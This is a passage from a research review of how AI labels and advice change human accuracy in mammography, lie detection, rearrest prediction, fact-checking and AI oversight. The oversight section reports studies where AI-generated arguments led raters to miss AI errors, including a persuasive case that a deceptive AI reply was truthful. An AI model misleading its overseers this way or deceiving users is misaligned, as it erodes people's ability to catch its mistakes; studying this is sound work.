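This is the earlier formula, *s·a − r·w*, with the error rate written out. Here *g* is the share of correctly labelled cases that people would get wrong alone, multiplied by *a*, and *h* is the share of wrongly labelled cases that they would get right alone, multiplied by *w*. The gain is zero when:

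*e* = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

Chanda and colleagues' counts are enough to calculate every term. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were initially wrong in 171 of those 644 (26.6%) and switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the 171, so *g* is 17.1 points. CORA was wrong in the other 92 decisions. Physicians were initially right in 48 of those (52.2%) and gave up their answer in 35.4% of the 48, so *h* is 18.5 points. The break-even error rate is 17.1 / (17.1 + 18.5), or 48%. CORA's actual error rate was 12.5%, which is why physicians gained so much on average even though each wrong answer from CORA lowered their accuracy slightly more than a right one raised it.

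The break-even rate falls quickly as people get better at the task. The next table uses the same physicians' acceptance rates (*a* = 64.3%, *w* = 35.4%) and assumes independent errors.

| Human alone | Error rate above which the label does harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 9% |

If someone accepts right and wrong labels equally often, the break-even rate is their own error rate.

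In most of the experiments with planted or selected errors, the labels were wrong much more often than those of a tool that a hospital would knowingly use. They were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' last 40 mammograms, 47% of the cases in the Nottingham study, half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial's treatment group and nearly all of the film questions. Labels that lower accuracy in such an experiment can therefore raise it in practice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial with pathologists, the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and adopting a wrong prediction did harm in 12 (0.2%).

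Planted errors can also exaggerate how much a single wrong label lowers accuracy. If researchers place them at random, many fall on cases that people would otherwise have got right. CORA's own errors fell on harder questions. Physicians working alone answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 73% of the questions that CORA got right.

But the formula treats *a* and *w* as fixed, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. The hospital radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's alerts after the first year may be an example. If *w* rises as the AI improves, each remaining error does more damage than an error in an experiment where the AI is often wrong.

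A display can also raise overall accuracy while causing more of the errors that matter most. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in the Nottingham study. The display then has to raise sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points to keep the total number of missed cancers the same.

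## Lie detection and rearrest: accurate labels that people reject, and when to show them

In the film and mammogram experiments, people lost accuracy by accepting wrong labels, but they can also lose it by rejecting correct ones. Rejecting correct labels can cause a large loss in lie detection because people distinguish lies from truths with about chance accuracy, as they do with fake written reviews, so an accurate AI could correct many of their mistakes.

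### A lie detector that people only partly followed

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analysed the answers of 373 people who had help from an AI lie detector. Each person read ten short accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half the accounts contained lies. A note explained why the writer might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer.

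The AI was fictitious. The researchers chose its verdicts so that 89% were right for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group its AI's accuracy. Each verdict appeared as a position on a scale from "certain lie" to "certainly true", which showed both the label and the AI's confidence. Participants answered on the same scale.

Loconte and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a true account is rated more truthful than a lie, rather than by the percentage of correct answers. With the accurate AI, people scored 0.76, while the AI alone scored 0.90. With the weak AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI alone scored 0.54, but this difference was not significant.

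People with the accurate AI must have reversed some of its labels. If they had kept them all and changed only how sure they were, they would have ranked at least 0.89 × 0.89, or 79%, of the pairs correctly. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell from it how much the accurate AI helped. But the gain was probably large, since unaided people scored close to 0.5 in earlier research.

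People's ratings were further from the AI's when the AI was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident predictions. But distance is a poor measure of rejection, because someone who ignored the AI and left every answer in the middle of the scale would be 5 points from an undecided verdict and 45 points from a very confident one.

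The ratings are more informative. The next table estimates them as the middle of each range of AI ratings plus the average distance that Loconte and colleagues report. Ratings run from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

| AI's verdict | AI's rating | People with the 89% AI | People with the 54% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 31 | 45 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 26 | 40 | 47 |
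| Lie, undecided | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| True, undecided | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| True, moderately confident | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| True, very confident | 95 | 80 | 72 |

With the accurate AI, a very confident accusation brought the average rating down to 31, while an undecided one left it at 53. Confident accusations were therefore more persuasive, but the average rating still stopped well short of the AI's certainty. These averages may combine people who followed the AI completely with others who overruled it.

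The researchers also assigned the confidence shown with each verdict at random, so the accurate AI's undecided verdicts were as likely to be right as its very confident ones. In a well-made display, more confident verdicts would be right more often. People could not know that the confidence was random because they never learned the correct answers.

### Why people might resist an accusation

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own skill at spotting lies. On a scale from "algorithm better" to "me better", even people who had used the 89% accurate AI rated themselves slightly above the middle on average. People who rated themselves higher also departed further from the AI (a correlation of 0.34). But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying the answers they had already given. Controlling for the ratings left the main pattern unchanged,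 so although overconfidence may help explain who departs from the AI, it doesn't explain why people depart further from accusations.

Another explanation comes from the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. According to this theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, which is sensible because most statements are true. The estimated ratings fit a mild version of the theory. At every level of confidence, the average of the ratings for "lie" and "true" verdicts was between 55 and 59, slightly on the trusting side. A constant lean towards trust, combined with a habit of moving only part of the way towards the AI's rating, would produce most of the pattern without any special aversion to confident accusations.

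The third explanation is that wrongly calling someone a liar has social consequences. The experiment offers little evidence on this, because participants earned nothing for accuracy and their judgments didn't affect the people who gave the accounts. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people were less willing to accuse others without an algorithm's support. Those who chose to see the algorithm's prediction were more likely to follow it when it predicted a lie than those who were shown it automatically. People may find it easier to accuse someone when they can put part of the blame on an algorithm, at least if they chose to see its prediction.

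### Flags before or after a video

The timing of a label may also affect how readily people follow it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* with clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the final round, two contestants each secretly choose whether to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk for about 20 seconds and almost always promise to split, but 46% steal.

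In a first experiment, people who watched these conversations predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. A machine-learning model that used facial expressions, speech, voice, age, sex and the size of the prize was right 65.6% of the time.

In the second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. One group had no help. The other two groups saw flags on four of the clips, one group before watching and the other after. Two flags marked the contestant as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. Three of the four flags were correct, but participants did not know how accurate the flags were. People who saw the flags after watching had been asked to think about their guess while they watched, but had not written it down.

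| | No flags | Flag before | Flag after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to split" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to steal" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct, "likely to split" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct, "likely to steal" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct, clips without a flag | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

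People's estimates for the two kinds of clip differed by about 6 points without flags, 38 points when the flag came first and 16 when it came afterwards. Accuracy on the flagged clips, averaged over both kinds, was 52% for people who saw no flags, 64% for those who saw the flag first and 55% for those who saw it afterwards. The gain from showing the flag afterwards was not statistically significant. About 3 points of the gain from showing it first may be luck, because that group was also more accurate on clips without a flag, even those it saw before the first flag appeared.

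Following every flag would have given 75% accuracy, a gain of 23 points. After allowing for the luck, people who saw the flags first achieved about two-fifths of that gain, and people who saw them afterwards achieved about an eighth.

Both groups had similar opinions of the flags' accuracy, so trust in the algorithm doesn't explain the difference. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since people who saw the flag first spent about as long on each clip (36.5 seconds) as those who saw it afterwards (38.2 seconds). Serra-Garcia and Gneezy favour confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who see "likely to steal" first may watch for signs of dishonesty, while people who have already decided that a contestant seems honest judge the flag against that impression. Participants' own accounts are consistent with this, as 40% said they had relied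 only on their own belief when the flag came afterwards, compared with 17% when it came first.

The results are also evidence against a general reluctance to accept accusations. When flags came first, "likely to steal" moved people's estimates by 21 points, compared with 11 for "likely to split". People may find it easier to accuse a stranger on an old game show than someone describing an operation, although neither stranger would learn of the accusation.

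Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies and found the same pattern. Advice had an effect in all nine studies where it came early and in none of the four where it came late. One of those four was a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which people read autobiographical statements and then saw the prediction of a model that was right 69% of the time. They overruled it so often that their accuracy did not differ significantly from chance.

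These studies differ in much more than timing, and changing people's decisions does not necessarily make them more accurate. The nine include the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's but became no more accurate, and one in which 79% of participants agreed with an expert system that was wrong. The 13 do not include several earlier experiments that varied the order directly and had less consistent results.

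### Rearrest: no effect of order

In one of these experiments, people's accuracy did not depend on whether they saw a risk tool's estimate before or after giving their own. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 crowd workers to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Workers read a short description of each offender, estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. After 14 practice cases with feedback, they judged 25 cases with the help of a statistical risk tool. About half saw the tool's probability before answering. The rest answered first, then saw the probability and could revise their answers.

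Workers were right 57.4% of the time when the tool's estimate came first and 57.6% when they answered first. The tool was right about 66% of the time, if any probability above 50% counts as a prediction of rearrest. In both groups, the workers' yes-or-no answers differed from the tool's in 34.6% of cases.

People's probability estimates ended closer to the tool's when they answered before seeing it. Those who answered first began an average of 18.8 points away from the tool's estimate and ended 13.3 points away, while those who saw it from the start ended 16.1 points away. This is the opposite of anchoring, the tendency of a final answer to stay close to the first figure a person sees. Being asked to reconsider, with the tool's figure as the only new information, may have drawn people's attention to that figure.

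The workers saw only a percentage, not a predicted label, which may explain why moving their estimates towards the tool's helped so little. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers predicted rearrest in 26% of the cases where their own estimate was below 50%. A worker could therefore lower an estimate from 60% to 45% because of the tool and still predict rearrest. Workers predicted rearrest for 59% of offenders, but only 42% were rearrested, and the tool gave about 30% of offenders a probability above 50%.

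The workers also took a median of 10 seconds per judgment. An opinion formed that quickly may be easy to give up, so the result may not apply to a judge who has spent hours on a case. (Berger and colleagues later reused the answers from the group that judged first to study a design in which the person never sees the label.)

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Specialists were much less willing to change their answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could change their answers. The AI gave a probability for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Answers were scored against the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists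 who had examined the images earlier.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the finding when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

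The "clearer findings" are the ones the researchers expected radiologists to disagree on least. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The differences in accuracy are small, with margins of error of several points when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here, as in the chest X-ray experiment, because only 7% of the findings were present.

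The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall. For yes-or-no questions, these figures suggest that the radiologists kept a wrong answer in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, judged by the earlier majority.

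The order mattered little for findings that need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed with it in 67% of their answers if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they saw it later. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings, which would reduce the flag's influence.

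Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the people who diagnosed first felt that the AI slowed them down more, and they gave lower ratings to its effect on their accuracy and confidence. Reopening a finished diagnosis may feel like extra work even when it takes little time.

People sometimes change an answer they gave before seeing the AI's. The dermatologists and other participants in Tschandl's skin-lesion study also committed to a diagnosis first, and seeing the AI's probabilities raised their accuracy by 13 points. The veterinary radiologists had 33 answers to review for each image, so they had less reason to reconsider any one answer.

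### Does deciding first protect people from bad advice?

The argument for asking people to decide first is that it makes them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that push people to reason about a case before accepting the AI's answer. Examples include asking for a decision first, delaying the AI's answer, and making people press a button to see it.

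These features reduced overreliance compared with showing only an explanation alongside the AI's recommendation. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for an inclination towards demanding thinking. This approach may therefore be least helpful to the people most likely to accept a label without thinking.

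Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gives people limited protection against its mistakes when they expect it to be good. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts and tried to pick the honest contestant in each. They then saw guesses from the language model GPT-4 and could keep their own answers or switch. The researchers selected transcripts on which the model's guesses were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

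The 60% advisor improved people's final answers whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 20% advisor made their answers significantly worse than they had been alone, even though they had already given an answer. That loss disappeared when Bhattacharya and colleagues told people how poor the advisor was. People who weren't told overestimated its accuracy, and the researchers attribute the harm to this. Because there were only five transcripts per advisor, the size of these effects may depend a good deal on which ones were used.

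### Choosing the order

Showing the label first tends to raise the acceptance of both correct and wrong labels, which are *a* and *w* in the earlier accounting. The effect on accuracy is:

Gain from showing the label first = *s* × (rise in *a*) − *r* × (rise in *w*)

As with explanations, if both rates rise equally, accuracy changes in proportion to the AI's accuracy minus the unaided person's. In that case, the order affects accuracy most when one is much more accurate than the other, and has no effect when they are equally accurate.

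Suppose people accept 60% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones when they see the label before answering, but 30% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones when they answer first. We can apply these invented rates to the two pairs from the first worked examples, again assuming independent errors.

| Human alone | AI alone | Label first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
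| 80% | 70% | 78.8% | 81.8% |

Showing the label first raises the weaker person's accuracy by 6 points compared with asking for an answer first. It lowers the stronger person's accuracy by 3 points, to below what that person achieves alone. Asking first keeps more of the stronger person's correct answers but leaves the weaker person with many mistakes that the AI could have fixed.

The game-show flags resemble the first row, since they were right 75% of the time on clips where unaided people were right 52%. In the veterinary study, seeing the AI's output at once raised accuracy on the clearer findings by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. By these figures, showing the output first is better as long as the AI is wrong less than roughly a third of the time, and it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. A clinic might still prefer to ask people for their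 own judgment first if the errors the AI introduces are more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's output from the start but requiring an extra step when a radiologist disagrees with a confident prediction about a critical finding. The radiologist would have to write down the reason, as judges do when they depart from sentencing guidelines, or ask a second radiologist. This would discourage radiologists from dismissing correct labels too easily. It would not catch wrong labels that they accept, because it applies only when they disagree with the AI.

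## Fact-checking and AI oversight: small averages that hide large effects

As in the chest X-ray experiment, AI help can improve some answers and worsen others, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Several experiments on fact-checking and on checking the behaviour of AI systems separate cases by whether the AI was right or wrong, or by whether it was confident. The effects within these groups are often large.

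### A probability beside each statement

Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, two of the economists behind the chest X-ray experiment, later studied fact-checking with Wolitzky in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They asked American adults on Prolific, who had no special training, to judge whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true or false. About 65% were true. Next to each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match the real frequencies, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

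GPT-4o had no internet access in this experiment, but participants could search the web, and each page included a Google link. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct answer and had a chance of earning another $20 for accurate probability estimates. They learned the right answer after each statement.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3%. The similar accuracy did not come from people copying the AI. The table groups the statements by the probability the AI assigned. The figures for people without the AI come from a second stage two months later.

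| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People without the AI | People who saw the AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% (average 24%) | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| 40% to 68% (average 57%) | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Above 68% (average 81%) | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Seeing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by 12 points on statements the AI rated as likely false and 5 points on those it rated as likely true, but they were still slightly less accurate than the AI. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its probability did not improve their accuracy, but they were about 7 points more accurate than the AI with or without it.

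People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. People who saw the AI's probabilities were about 10% less likely to click the Google link or to report using an outside source than people who didn't. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly overall.

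The researchers think people's overconfidence in their own knowledge was a bigger problem. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's probability its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment, by contrast, seemed to give the AI too little weight without overrating themselves. The researchers guess that professionals know their own limits but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. They had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

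### Letting the AI decide the easy statements

The second stage tested whether it is better to show people the AI's prediction on only some statements and let the AI decide the others. To choose which, Agarwal and colleagues compared how often people and the AI are right at each AI probability *x*. If the AI's probabilities match the real frequencies, following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The first stage had measured how often people are right when they see *x*. At *x* = 50%, for example, following the AI is right half the time, and people were right 62% of the time. People did better between 33% and 69%, and the AI did better outside that range.

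Each of about 2,000 participants then judged statements under five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | No prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every statement | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the average probability for the rest | 74.7% |
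| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI alone | | 73.3% |

Showing people the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points when people judged every statement. When the AI had already decided the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing its probability added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Seeing the probability had helped mainly on the statements where the AI was confident, which people no longer judged.

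The complementarity here came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. The best arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, while people who saw every prediction and made every decision were about a point less accurate than the AI. There was also little left to gain from a better display, since a statistical formula using both the AI's probability and the assisted person's answer reached 75.3%.

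The experiment used a 2024 model, so the August 2026 version of the paper also estimates results for GPT-5.6 Sol. With web search, Sol classified 86.4% of a sample of these statements correctly. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, their projected accuracy is 83.0%, more than 3 points below Sol's accuracy alone. With the best division of statements between people and Sol, people would decide 13.9% of them, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%.

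These projections assume that people would respond to "80% likely to be true" from Sol as they did to the same figure from GPT-4o. People who know how good the newer model is might follow it more. Some of Sol's apparent errors are mistakes in the data. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

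### Headlines that the AI could not judge

A model with no current information is less able to fact-check news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact check by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) under every headline, others could click to see it, and a control group saw only the headlines. About half of the 2,159 participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

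ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false and giving uncertain answers for 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with a fact check under every headline than in the control group, a difference that was not significant. But belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1. Those six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Belief in the headlines ChatGPT labelled correctly did not change significantly, so participants benefited little from its accuracy on false headlines.

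These figures could depend heavily on the particular stories, because one group had only four headlines and the other had two. The second result is still interesting because most designers would want an AI to display "I'm not sure" when it is uncertain. Readers may have taken that message to mean that the story was at least plausible.

Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. DeVerna and colleagues present this as a contrast between human and AI fact checks, but the two kinds differed in more than their source. Each human fact check opened with a plain statement of whether the claim was true or false, and added whether the publisher was trustworthy. Most of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT mostly failed to judge. The researchers also collected the data on human fact checks a year after the rest. Together, these details suggest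 that clear and correct fact checks improve discernment regardless of who writes them.

When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact check of a headline, they were much more likely to believe false headlines whose fact check they opened, even when it correctly called the headline false. They may have opened fact checks for stories they already believed, so this doesn't mean that the fact checks made them believe the headlines.

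### Search evidence without a verdict

An assistant that searches the web can show people the material it found as well as its verdict, and people might do better with the material alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters from Prolific checked single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search for evidence, quote it, reason about each claim and give a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate".

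On 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of several raters 71.3%. Using the raters' vote on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest was right 89.3% of the time overall.

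Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then judged the harder sentences with different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
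| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's full case were about 15 points more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right, and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Average accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which was not significant, so someone who looked only at the average might conclude that raters had ignored the assistant.

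Showing raters the AI's verdict without reasons or confidence helped when the verdict was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, but it did not significantly raise accuracy overall. When the AI's confidence was added, wrong verdicts did significant harm. Another group of raters, who saw opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate", did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them skipped the text, which was twice as long as in any other display. A bonus for accurate raters, tested separately, did not reduce overreliance on the full case.

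Quoted evidence was the only help that raised overall accuracy significantly, and it didn't make wrong verdicts more harmful. This is plausible because a rater who reads the source can reach a different conclusion from the AI. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and one result this strong (*p* = 0.023) could easily appear by chance among nine comparisons. In a later round open to all earlier participants, raters who saw the evidence brought the divided system's accuracy to 91.3%, though practice may explain part of that gain.

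Practice mattered a lot. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the 280 hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made people significantly less accurate. The raters had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct (*s*) and more correct answers to lose (*r*). A display that suits beginners may therefore need to change as they improve.

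### Checking AI behaviour

AI developers rely on people to judge whether a model's output is safe, honest or correct, a task researchers call oversight. They often give these people an AI assistant because the outputs have become long and hard to check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters two candidate answers on questions where the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain came mainly from raters adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

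Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, published in October 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight data sets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Other items tested facts, reasoning and cultural knowledge, with cultural questions making up almost a third of the total.

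Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of assistance and three with another. The most common answer of each three counts as the committee's answer. The two kinds of assistance were:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three possible answers with a short argument for each, in random order and without its confidence.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into smaller questions and filled in those it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers, supplied the missing ones and reviewed the final answer.

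Committees were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks, so the assistance made hardly any difference overall. The next table splits the items by whether the model behind each kind of assistance had answered correctly on its own. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the shares that Shi and colleagues report.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
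|---|---|---|---|
| No help, split by Sonnet's answers | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, split by Gemini's answers | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With candidate answers, committees were 7.3 points more accurate on the items Sonnet got right and 16.1 points less accurate on those it got wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so the gains added 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points to the average and the losses subtracted 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6, for a net fall of 0.8 points. With subtasks, the gains added 7.3 points to the average and the losses subtracted 5.3, for a net rise of 2 points.

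### What the average hides from an overseer

For someone who needs as many right answers as possible, the average is the correct measure, and by that measure the subtasks helped slightly. But an overseer already has the model's answer, so the committee is useful only when the model is wrong and the committee's members notice.

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unaided committees answered roughly 500 of these correctly, while committees with candidate answers got only about 280 right. The assistance therefore eliminated more than 40% of the corrections people would have made without it. These were the models' own mistakes, unlike the planted errors on mammograms.

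Committees with candidate answers lost 220 corrections, but they also gave about 190 fewer wrong answers on items Sonnet had got right. In oversight, each of those wrong answers would be a false alarm, so the tradeoff is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more harm than a missed error. Committees with subtasks lost about 210 corrections and avoided about 290 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. When the missed error is a dangerous action by an AI agent, it will usually do far more harm than that.

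In the household robot tasks, unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, so the share they misjudged rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%, respectively. Their accuracy on safe plans rose. People had a lot to contribute on these tasks. Among the tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, unaided committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted.

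On one item from the deception data set, raters who saw Sonnet's arguments did worse than unaided raters. An AI had given a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information about it. The official answer is that this reply was deceptive, and all three unaided raters said so. Sonnet gave one argument that the reply was truthful and another that the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three raters who saw these arguments chose "not deceptive".

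In that data set, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked one of the candidates picked the right one. The raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. Difficulty explains part of this result, since unaided committees were right on only about 28% of the held-out deception items that Sonnet got wrong. But 11% is well below that, so listing the correct answer did not protect people from a persuasive case for the wrong one.

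Both methods did raise committee accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on one small data set about bias and fairness. On the held-out items from this set, unaided committees were right 38% of the time, Gemini 72% and Sonnet 84%. As with the fake hotel reviews, people had the most to gain where the AI was much more accurate than they were.

### Limits of the oversight study

Neither kind of assistance was a single predicted label, so we can't tell from these results what a label alone would have done. Raters also had less to do on the subtasks than the researchers had planned. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

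The comparison was not randomised either. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies between July 23 and August 22, 2026, with different raters for each condition within a data set. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements on the household tasks, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for subtasks. If those 11 were especially careful, some of the apparent loss of accuracy on unsafe plans comes from who took part. But the pattern does not depend on one large data set. When the researchers weighted all eight data sets equally, individual raters were still less accurate on items the model got wrong, by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 points with subtasks.

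The assistants also had no web search, while the models used for the AI-alone baseline had it on the factual and cultural questions. On those two data sets, a rater could therefore receive worse advice than the baseline suggests. Some items in the "model right" column may have come with wrong advice, and some in the "model wrong" column with right advice. With candidate answers, committee accuracy on the 300 factual questions fell by 26.3 points. That drop alone is enough to turn a gain of about one point on all the other items into the overall loss of 0.8.

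Committee size can also distort such comparisons. The researchers initially included older judgements, so the unaided committees on the factual questions averaged more than seven people, while the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so this difference made assistance look worse than it was. The researchers removed the older judgements before calculating the results reported here.

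### Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's

If people and the AI correct different errors, a system could collect both answers and choose between them. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and unaided committees were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong, so an ideal chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would reach 78.0%. The same calculation gives about 72.5% for committees that had seen Sonnet's candidate answers. An ideal chooser would also gain more from pairing a model with people than from pairing it with another model. On the held-out items, it would reach 78% to 79% when choosing between a model and the unaided committee, compared with 75% when choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

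In practice, whoever chooses between the human's and the AI's answers doesn't know which is right and has to use clues such as confidence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, adjustment and human–AI pairing, with several rules for choosing in each. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some rules helped a little. One used the unaided committees' answers to raise Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0% over all the held-out items.

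This result is worse than the one Jain and colleagues got by giving the low-confidence sentences to people. Their AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on that one task. They also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which somewhat overstates it. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on one set of items and tested them on others, including two data sets they had not used for fitting.

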